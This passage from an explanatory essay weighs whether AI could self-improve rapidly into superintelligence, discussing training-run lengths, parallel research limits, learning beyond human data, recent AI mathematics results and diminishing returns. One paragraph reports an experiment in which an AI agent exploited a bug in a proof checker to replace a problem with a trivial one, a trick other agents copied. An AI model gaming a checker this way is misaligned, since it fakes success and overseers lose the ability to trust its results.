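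For a 1,000-fold rise, the time in the asymptote row is less than three months shorter than in the two rows above it. The rise takes more than three times as long if rounds stay at three months than if they shrink to half a month, so the total time depends heavily on how short a company can make them.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time needed for each improvement could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements take decades, such as replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. Improving how a model is trained takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) within seconds, but the gains will probably run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

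Ord thinks growth could speed up while the rounds get shorter, continue at a high but steady exponential rate once the rounds are as short as they can get, and finally level off. The steady phase could still be very fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

Outsiders would struggle to tell these patterns apart as they happened. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the process, so a few months of rising growth rates can't settle it. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times. The choice of scale can also mislead. METR's time horizon could go to infinity once an AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to keep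 learning.

### How long training takes

Training runs are probably the most important of the slow steps. Chan and colleagues report that a run can take three months or more, and until recently runs were getting longer. Epoch AI examined 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that training time for the leading ones grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

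The length of a training run has an economic limit, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and will overtake a run that goes on too long. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) put this limit at 14 to 15 months in *The longest training run*. With newer data, Epoch AI lowered it to about nine months, with a range of six to 14, and expected companies to reach it around 2027.

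The same reasoning implies that training runs would get shorter in a software intelligence explosion. A company that starts a run a month later loses a month of computing but can use methods that have improved for another month. In a simple model, the best length in years is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the factor by which efficiency grows each year. Epoch AI's figures are 3 for algorithms and 1.35 for chips, or 4.05 combined, which gives a best length of 1/ln(4.05) years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved at ten times that pace, the best length would be about one month. A laboratory that kept to three-month runs would spend much of its time training with outdated methods.

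Shortening training runs uses up efficiency gains that could have made the model more capable. Cutting a run from 90 days to three takes a 30-fold efficiency gain, or about five doublings.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would delay an explosion. It assumes that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, a sixth doubling is needed to halve the length of the training run, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios most, because where one doubling would otherwise have been enough, two are needed.

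This estimate assumes that companies shorten training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also simulated a sudden start, in which the first AI that can automate research arrives after a long training run and software immediately improves about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table gives the time until simulated ability becomes infinite, which represents the end of the explosion.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
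|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion last two to three and a half times as long. Chan and colleagues' figures for λ and β imply about 2.6 doublings, which falls between the second and third rows of the table. Even in the slowest case, the explosion ends after a little over two years. However, the AI in the simulation improves continuously during training, so there are no separate rounds and no minimum generation time. With a minimum generation time, ability could not become infinite, and the last stages would take longer than in the table.

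A company can also improve a model without training a new one. It can give the model more practice at particular tasks, better tools or better instructions, or reduce the computing power it needs so that the same chips can run more copies. Forethought's simulation includes no retraining for these gains, which could allow a very fast start. Meanwhile, researchers can keep looking for better algorithms while the next model is training. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how much slow processes would hold back progress, and consider it unclear how much these workarounds can help.

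### How many researchers can work at once?

Even with enough chips and short training runs, a laboratory has to find useful work for all its AI researchers to do at the same time. Duplicating work is less useful in research than in manufacturing, because two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that growth models neglect this limit. These models allow for some duplicated effort but assume that each doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same proportion, however large the workforce is.

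Trammell adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which covers everything that helps researchers divide up work, do it in parallel and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing until the technology improves. By contrast, in Jones's equation with λ = 0.5, adding them would make progress ten times as fast.

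Part of the limit comes from experiments, because many of their steps depend on earlier results. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes faster chips or better methods. The rest comes from coordination, because researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and agree on which directions to pursue.

AIs have some advantages in working together, because copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects that replacing people with AIs could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of today's AIs share biases, so a thousand of them may pursue the same few ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make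 AI teams more varied than human ones.

How much this delays superintelligence depends on how quickly the tools for working in parallel improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the standard results hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the workforce is developing, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

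Researchers have barely studied how fast these coordination tools improve. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Long projects also slow down as the easy ideas run out, so keeping the time short would help separate that effect from the slowdown caused by crowding. Repeating the experiment with better coordination software would show how quickly the limit can rise.

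## Can AI surpass the people it learned from?

Forecasts of a fast takeoff assume that AI will be as easy to improve after it reaches human level as before. Until then, people write most of the text that language models learn from and grade much of the models' work. Once models surpass people, nobody can write better examples than the models can, and fewer and fewer people can tell good work from bad. Superintelligence may therefore be harder to reach than human-level AI, however many AI systems a laboratory can run as researchers.

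### The limit of imitation

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in text that people wrote, so it does best by giving each continuation the probability that a human author would. If half of all authors get a question wrong, a model that imitates them perfectly will get it wrong half the time too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on the later stages of training, likewise says that a model that copies its demonstrators perfectly will only match them, and that more demonstrations of the same kind won't improve it further.

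Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this limit in *Transcendence* and found a way round it. In their setting, a model learns to imitate a group of experts answering questions. With unlimited data, the model reproduces the average of their behaviour, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best score in the group.

To get past the limit, the model has to make the experts' mistakes less often than they do. Developers can adjust a setting called temperature, τ, which replaces each answer's probability p with one proportional to p^(1/τ). At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. As τ approaches zero, the model gives the most probable answer nearly every time, which amounts to a vote among the people it learned from.

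Suppose ten chess players face the same position. Four find the best move, and the other six each make a different mistake. A model that imitates them plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature τ = 1, 73% of the time at τ = 0.5, and always when τ is near zero. But if all six had made the same mistake, the model would always make that mistake when τ is near zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from the chess website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. They gave their models only lists of moves and results, not the board or the rules. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 at a temperature close to zero. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues link to less diverse data. Voting removes mistakes that players make independently, but not the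 ones they share.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two more ways for a model to outperform everyone it imitates. It can follow whoever knows the subject, if people write more about what they understand, as lawyers do about law. It can also combine facts that no single author knows. If one author knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country the town is in, the model may work out the country of birth. The researchers trained small models on text by simulated experts about a fictional world. With 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts and wrong in different ways about the rest, the voting method gave the correct answer to more than 80% of the questions.

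All three methods need a varied group of authors. The methods help explain why a chatbot can discuss more subjects competently than any one person, but superintelligence requires more than breadth. A model that follows the best expert in every field can only match the best human in each one. Combining facts could take it further, though nobody knows how far. The supply of text is also running short. Chan and colleagues expect that, after 2028, people will add text to the internet too slowly to sustain even today's pace of AI progress.

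### Marking superhuman work

Developers also train models on the models' own answers. In the standard method, as the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora explains in Physics World, a model produces many solutions to a large bank of questions, and developers refine it using the ones people have labelled correct. This raises the limit on how good a model can become, because people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have produced, just as a weak chess player can see who won a game. Once the graders can't tell which of two answers is better, however, they start to favour whichever looks more convincing.

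Within a few months in 2026, AI systems produced more solutions than mathematicians could grade. Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (*Washington Post*) that thirty mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade AI solutions to ten research problems. Seven of the problems received a passing grade across the four AI systems that took part. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. With three mathematicians per problem, as at Harvard, grading them would have taken more than 1,100 people.

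In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release "industrial pollution". They argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed its proof, and that human attention is too scarce to do this for proofs produced on this scale. Their complaint is mainly about understanding, but training an AI requires only a reliable signal of whether its answers are right.

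### The abstraction barrier

Even with perfect marking, an AI might lack the concepts it needs to go further. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the abstraction barrier. AI systems trained mainly on the products of human thought are very good at absorbing and recombining human concepts, but they may be unable to form new ones. If so, they would surpass people only in speed and memory.

The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, who argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts because something that has experiences must first connect physical reality to symbols. This philosophical claim is contested, but the practical worry doesn't depend on it. People formed concepts such as force and causality over a long period by observing the world, proposing explanations and testing them, whereas today's models take those concepts from text.

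Genewein and colleagues illustrate the worry with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on the usual quantity of text, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. That seems right for a model that only reads, though no individual living before Newton would have reached relativity either. The conclusion is less clear for a model that could run experiments for years and keep what it learned.

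If new concepts have to come from observation, AI also faces what the report calls the "embodied bottleneck". An AI could propose a new physical law in seconds, but someone would still have to test it against reality. Chemical reactions take time, heavy objects are slow to move, and nobody can precisely simulate a new organism or a complex weather system over long periods. Intelligence might then grow at the pace of experimental science rather than computing.

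Genewein and colleagues present the barrier as an open question. They note that it might keep each AI near the human level without preventing a very large group of AIs from becoming superintelligent. To overcome the barrier, they propose training AI through interaction with its environment, which developers already do in a limited form.

### Learning by trial and error

A model can learn from its own attempts, without anyone supplying a solution, if there is a reliable way to check whether they succeeded. This is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a computer can test easily and reliably, such as writing a program that has to pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, a checker tests each one, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely.

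Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. In 10,000 attempts it produces about ten solutions, possibly ones that no person has written down. If training on them raises its success rate to one in 100, the next 10,000 attempts yield about 100 solutions. But if the model never succeeds, there are no solutions to reinforce. The problems therefore need to be hard enough for the model to learn from and easy enough that it sometimes solves them.

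*RLVE* (2025) shows how much the choice of problems can matter. It started with a small language model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 hours of chip time on about 136,000 problems. Training the model on automatically checked puzzles that adapted to its ability raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.4 percentage points in about 1,100 more hours. Continuing on the old problems for 3,600 hours added only 0.5 points. The puzzles were exercises rather than realistic tasks, and some of the skill carried over to different problems, though those were still reasoning tests.

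The best-known precedent is the board game Go. Google DeepMind first trained its program AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, then had it play against itself. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. That October, the company introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and never studied a human game. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020).

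AlphaGo Zero improved by learning from its own search. Before each move, its neural network suggested promising options, and a search explored how the game might continue after each one. The search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then taught the network to suggest that move immediately, so later searches started from better suggestions. AlphaGo Zero also differed from the older AlphaGo in other ways, so their match doesn't prove that human games had held the older program back, but it does show that a program could far surpass people without learning from human games.

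Go is unusually well suited to this method because its rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games, and every game ends with a clear winner. It also provides little evidence about the abstraction barrier, because the programmers had already translated the game into symbols.

Language models can get worse when they are trained repeatedly on their own unchecked output. Genewein and colleagues suggest a process similar to AlphaGo Zero's, in which a model uses extra computation to improve its answers and a successor learns to produce the improved answers directly.

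The checker has to be sound, because training rewards whatever it accepts. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found that a bug in the automated proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Several other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but had no power to stop the cheating.

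### How long machines took to cross the human range

Games also show how long machines took to go from a human beginner's level to beyond the best players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the start in 1957, when the first complete chess program played at a rating of about 800, typical of a beginner. It puts the end in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and passed the highest human rating. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, nine years earlier, but one match didn't prove it was the stronger player overall.

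The table adds Grace's estimate for Go, an estimate for the strategy video game StarCraft from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), and two shorter results from AI Impacts.

| Task | Range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | about 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | more than 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | more than 30 years |
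| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | about 21 years |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

The early dates are rough. The 1957 chess rating, for example, comes from an unsourced diagram. Even so, the range of human skill in these games was clearly wide, and machines took decades to go from beginner to champion.

Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. By 2020, the best program had a rating of 3558, compared with a human record of 2882. If the two rating lists were comparable, the best person could expect to score about two points in 100 games against that program. There was no reason for progress to slow near the champion's level, because the programs relied on search rather than on copying champions.

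These decades are a poor guide to the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. For most of them, people wrote the programs by hand and waited for faster computers, and the programs did nothing to improve themselves. Most of the 30 years in Go went into finding a suitable learning method. Once researchers had one, getting from beginner to superhuman play took far less time. In three days of training, AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to beating the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

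### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Mathematics is a harder test than Go, because nobody can list the possible moves and experts had worked on many of the problems for decades without solving them. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that leading models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that this didn't necessarily mean models would succeed in research, since olympiad problems have known answers.

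Research results followed within a year. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying he would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000, though Willison (2026) points out that the company didn't reveal what it spent on problems it failed to solve. By the autumn, an AI had also solved, in 88 hours, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward.

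OpenAI's October release clarified the success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 major open problems and got results on 372, or about 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of those results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions in special cases. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

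On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis in 2012 as their example of a problem that needs insight. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years.

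Computers confirmed the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities describe four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the logic. Two of those programs have been mathematically proven not to accept a false proof. People only had to make sure the computers were checking the right statement, even though human graders could not have marked the proof itself.

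djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the wider change by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a year was four. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls counts from existing lists a crude measure, because they don't capture how valuable each result is. But a jump of this size is hard to explain by the choice of list.

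In about 16 months, AI therefore went from the level of the best school students to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. People still contributed to some of the results. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what an expert and an AI can do together, but it isn't by itself evidence that the AI could have found the proof alone.

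The results are also relevant to the abstraction barrier. Schneier wrote in August, in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, that AI's advances were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. Later data don't support the emphasis on counterexamples. Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's October results and a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

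The point about known techniques has held up better. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two unrelated problems both used a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and mathematicians have not yet established which of its ideas are new. Rubinstein has begun a guide to it, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which runs to 265 pages and still takes thirteen of the steps as given. These results show that AI can go well beyond what people had achieved with the same material by recombining old concepts, though they don't show that it can form new ones.

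### Work without a quick test

A superintelligence has to far exceed people at nearly everything, including work that no computer can grade. Chan and colleagues say the key question is how widely learning from fast, reliable checks will generalise.

Even in mathematics, a proof checker can't mark all of the work. Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, argues that choosing which questions to ask is often at least half the work, and that an AI can't do it by trying everything. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^102 possible lines of 60 characters. A machine that settled one every microsecond would settle only about 10^22 in a billion years. Mathematicians somehow find the important questions while ignoring nearly all the others. There are no good tests of this skill and no automatic reward for training it, so Ord sees little evidence either way that AI has it.

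Ord considers founding a new field even more important. Probability theory and the geometry of curved spaces gave mathematicians concepts that let them ask new kinds of questions. Ord points out that someone could have explained the main ideas of curved geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet people took another two thousand years to think of them. This suggests that such ideas are hard to find even when they need little background knowledge. It may also mean that many simple ideas are still undiscovered, and that an AI with the right kind of curiosity could find them faster than people found the earlier ones. Ord accepts that AI may acquire these abilities, perhaps very quickly.

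Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) explains why AI's success with open problems may make it look more capable than it is. Mathematicians prize these problems partly because solving one is the easiest way to verify that work is new and interesting, since someone has already chosen the question and judged that it matters. AI has therefore made its fastest progress on the part of research where people had set a clear goal.

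Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the ability to ask deep questions, and that AI research needs this ability less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and they can measure whether a method does either. Patel gives the transformer as an example. Many researchers had already found that attention, its central mechanism, was useful, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Persistence and a talent for connecting known ideas might have been enough to do so.

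This argument is strongest for small improvements that a laboratory can test in hours. It's weaker for ideas whose value appears only in a very large training run, and for judging whether a model is more intelligent in general or merely better at the tests. Researchers have begun to test how well AI chooses experiments, which gives more direct evidence than mathematics does.

In biology, feedback is slow, noisy and expensive. If an AI proposed a treatment that raised the recovery rate from 50% to 55%, a trial would need about 1,600 patients in each of two groups to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. That trial might take years, whereas a computer can check many short proofs in a second. Running more trials at once would help, but not when the design of each trial depends on the result of the last.

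Strategy can be even harder to judge. A company can't rerun the same decade with a different plan, and its success depends partly on luck and on what its competitors do. A model can practice in a simulation, but it learns what works there, even when that depends on errors in the simulation. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AIs could set problems for one another or compete directly, which would keep the difficulty rising without human examples. They also suggest measuring success by scientific progress, but this gives sparse feedback, so learning from it would be slow.

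Skills learned on checkable tasks may still carry over to other work. Planning, noticing errors and trying a different approach are useful in biology and business as well as in proofs, and the *RLVE* experiment found some transfer between reasoning tasks. GPT-6 Astra scores much lower for automating work than for advanced mathematics, which suggests that the transfer is incomplete so far. If this pattern lasts, AI could be far beyond people in mathematics and programming for years before it surpasses them at nearly everything.

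How long that gap lasts depends partly on how much feedback an AI needs. People learn useful lessons from a handful of experiments or a single failed business, while today's models often need thousands of attempts. Finding a way for models to learn from less data is an AI research problem, and developers can test candidate methods on a computer. An AI that first became superhuman at checkable work might therefore help find a way for its successors to learn from slower and scarcer feedback. Those successors would still have to wait for the results of physical experiments.

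## Does each further gain in intelligence cost more than the last?

Even when an AI gets good feedback, each improvement to it may take more work than the one before. Bostrom's book expresses this with a simple relation, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

rate of gain in intelligence = effort applied / recalcitrance

Effort means design work, with better work counting for more, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of intelligence.

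Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, and doubling its intelligence doubles the effort it can supply. Suppose also that at its starting rate of improvement, it would double its intelligence in a year. How long it takes to go much further depends on how recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement, changes as it advances.

| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain |
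|---|---|---|
| halves | 11 months | 12 months |
| stays the same | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| doubles | 9 years | 99 years |
| quadruples | 50 years | 5,000 years |

In the second row, growth is exponential, as it is when r equals 1. Each doubling takes twice as much work as the last because it adds twice as many units, but the AI also supplies twice the effort. Gains can therefore keep getting harder without slowing takeoff, as long as the work they require grows no faster than the effort the AI can supply.

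Bostrom's example uses the assumption in the first row. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that in this example intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level shortly before the end of month 18, and then becomes infinite.

### Reasons for the cost to rise or fall

Thorstad, a philosopher, compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and those that remain are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Replacing the researchers with AI wouldn't bring the easy discoveries back. Once AI passes the human level, developers also lack a smarter mind to copy.

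Bostrom saw several ways in which recalcitrance could be low instead. Developers might lack only one key insight, or they might be able to buy much more hardware for a system that already works. Participants in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion were unconvinced, pointing out that any large project could in principle be one insight away from success, though this rarely happens, and that developers would probably have used cheap hardware before reaching the human level.

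Improvements can also make one another more valuable. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of an innovation that costs $1 million and improves everything a company does by 1%. It is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, better algorithms and additional hardware each make the other worth more to an AI developer. This effect could offset some of the rising cost of new ideas, but nobody knows how much.

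### Do better minds design better minds?

Good's argument assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be a better designer of machines. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examined that assumption by dividing the argument into three premises:

1. People will build an AI at least as intelligent as the average person.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be an AI more intelligent than any person.
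3. Soon after that, there will be an AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

The last of these is a very high bar for superintelligence. Chalmers, also a philosopher, took "soon" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" was also reasonable. The premises assume that no disaster or deliberate decision stops the work.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't produce a genius by getting better at it. A more exact simulation of a brain wouldn't be more intelligent than the original either. Chalmers expected machine learning to be different, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Developers now routinely do both.

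The third premise requires what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises 100-fold in 49 generations. At three months per generation, this takes about 12 years, so the thesis alone doesn't make takeoff fast.

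Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural threat to the argument. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and keep halving, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If the later gains are instead a half, a third and a quarter of the first 10%, and so on, intelligence can grow without limit, but the first doubling takes about 620 generations, or 155 years at three months per generation.

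To support the thesis, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He considered the difference in their design abilities relatively small, yet Turing helped design the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, can't show that returns won't diminish over many generations. He also argues that the comparison confuses intelligence with design ability, because some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still unable to design a computer.

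Both objections are fair, but the thesis only has to hold for one kind of AI, and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. Chalmers also showed that the argument works without a general measure of intelligence. An ability such as programming could reinforce itself, with each system writing a successor that programs better. Someone would then have to show that other abilities rise along with programming, which Chalmers called a substantive open question.

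### What Moore's law says about recalcitrance

Bostrom based his assumption of falling recalcitrance on the history of computing. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while effort stays constant, recalcitrance must halve with every doubling. Thorstad replies that chipmakers had to increase research effort 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 to keep Moore's law going.

This correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over that period, so the research effort behind each additional transistor still fell by a factor of about 165,000. Yudkowsky similarly observes that Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but more slowly than the power of its chips.

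Thorstad's other, more serious objection is that the number of transistors on a chip doesn't measure intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

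How discouraging this is depends on the scale used. Ratings in chess and Go are logarithmic, so every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, and a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers acknowledged that if his own argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic version of the same scale. Bostrom's relation also depends on the scale, and it can't be used to calculate a date until someone defines a unit of intelligence. Estimates of r avoid the problem by measuring software efficiency, but greater efficiency isn't the same as greater intelligence.

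Thorstad concludes that nobody has given good reasons to expect accelerating growth to continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. He gives the example of world population, which grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

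Thorstad's conclusion is compatible with superintelligence within decades. He notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an intelligence explosion. That would still be fast compared with most technologies. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to modest advances beyond current knowledge.

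### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from evolution, the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. If each gain were much harder than the last, natural selection should have needed much longer for the later steps. But modern humans did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the more ape-like *Australopithecus*. Yudkowsky expects an AI that improved itself to progress much faster, because it would have foresight and become more intelligent as it went, unlike natural selection.

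The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, so our ancestors did not need a hundredfold increase in hardware to reach human intelligence, although their brains' "algorithms" also improved over millions of years. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If more thinking had brought little benefit, better algorithms would have let our ancestors save energy by having smaller brains. Their brains grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

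This is reasonable evidence that costs did not rise steeply on the way to human intelligence, but it doesn't show whether they rise steeply beyond it. Yudkowsky sees no reason for further gains to become sharply more difficult just above the level humans happened to reach. For example, human heads have to fit through the birth canal, a limit that has nothing to do with how intelligent a mind can be.

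The fossil record is also hard to interpret. Yudkowsky says that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, so later gains could have been harder even if they took about as long as earlier ones. Most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is probably in how their brains work, so fossils are little help in judging how much brain size alone matters. There is also a selection effect, because observers exist only where intelligence evolved. Even a very unlikely series of steps would look successful to those who resulted from it.

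Another objection is that humans benefited from gains that can happen only once. Language lets people combine what they know and pass it on, so a person can start from discoveries that took thousands of years to make. Most of our advantage over chimpanzees might come from this, rather than from better individual brains. An AI can't gain the same advantage by inventing language again.

Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only slightly past this threshold. People share knowledge slowly through speech and writing, whereas AIs could copy complete skills. But he acknowledges that going from no sharing to a little might help much more than going from a little to perfect sharing. Even if he is right about the returns, the evolutionary evidence doesn't show how long the engineering would take. Yudkowsky estimates that superintelligence could arrive anywhere from seconds to years after sustained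 self-improvement starts.

### How far ahead could a better mind see?

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) used research on human experts to examine how much is left to gain from more intelligence. Experts recognise familiar patterns and imagine how a situation could develop. According to this research, people can usually keep track of only about three causes and six steps in these mental simulations. Computer models can handle thousands of variables, though they can't yet combine all kinds of knowledge as flexibly as people do.

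Forecasting contests suggest that ordinary human judgment can be improved on. In the first year of one large contest, superforecasters had an average error score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants and 0.5 for random guessing. The superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. They probably did not consider vastly more factors, so a moderate improvement in thinking may be enough to predict events much further ahead.

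Some things remain unpredictable, however intelligent the forecaster. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather twice as precisely then adds two days to the useful forecast, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely adds only twenty. Long-term politics may be even harder to predict. In one study that lasted about fifteen years, experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Psychologists who discussed the result imagined how different the twentieth century would have been if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, which nobody could have predicted decades in advance.

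Sotala argues that these limits don't keep AI near the human level. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories and tools, so a subject that people find unpredictable may be predictable in principle. An AI also doesn't need a perfect plan. A chess master can't foresee the whole game but still responds to each new position better than a novice does.

Genewein and colleagues list harder limits, including the speed of light, the energy computation requires and mathematical questions that no program can answer. They add that these limits rarely settle whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible.

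Sotala found no practical minimum for the time AI would need to become superhuman, and concluded that days or weeks remained plausible. But the lack of a known minimum isn't evidence that the time will be short. Sotala expected larger mental simulations to require better software as well as more hardware, and the dispute is over how much effort it would take to find that software.

### Faster, more numerous or better

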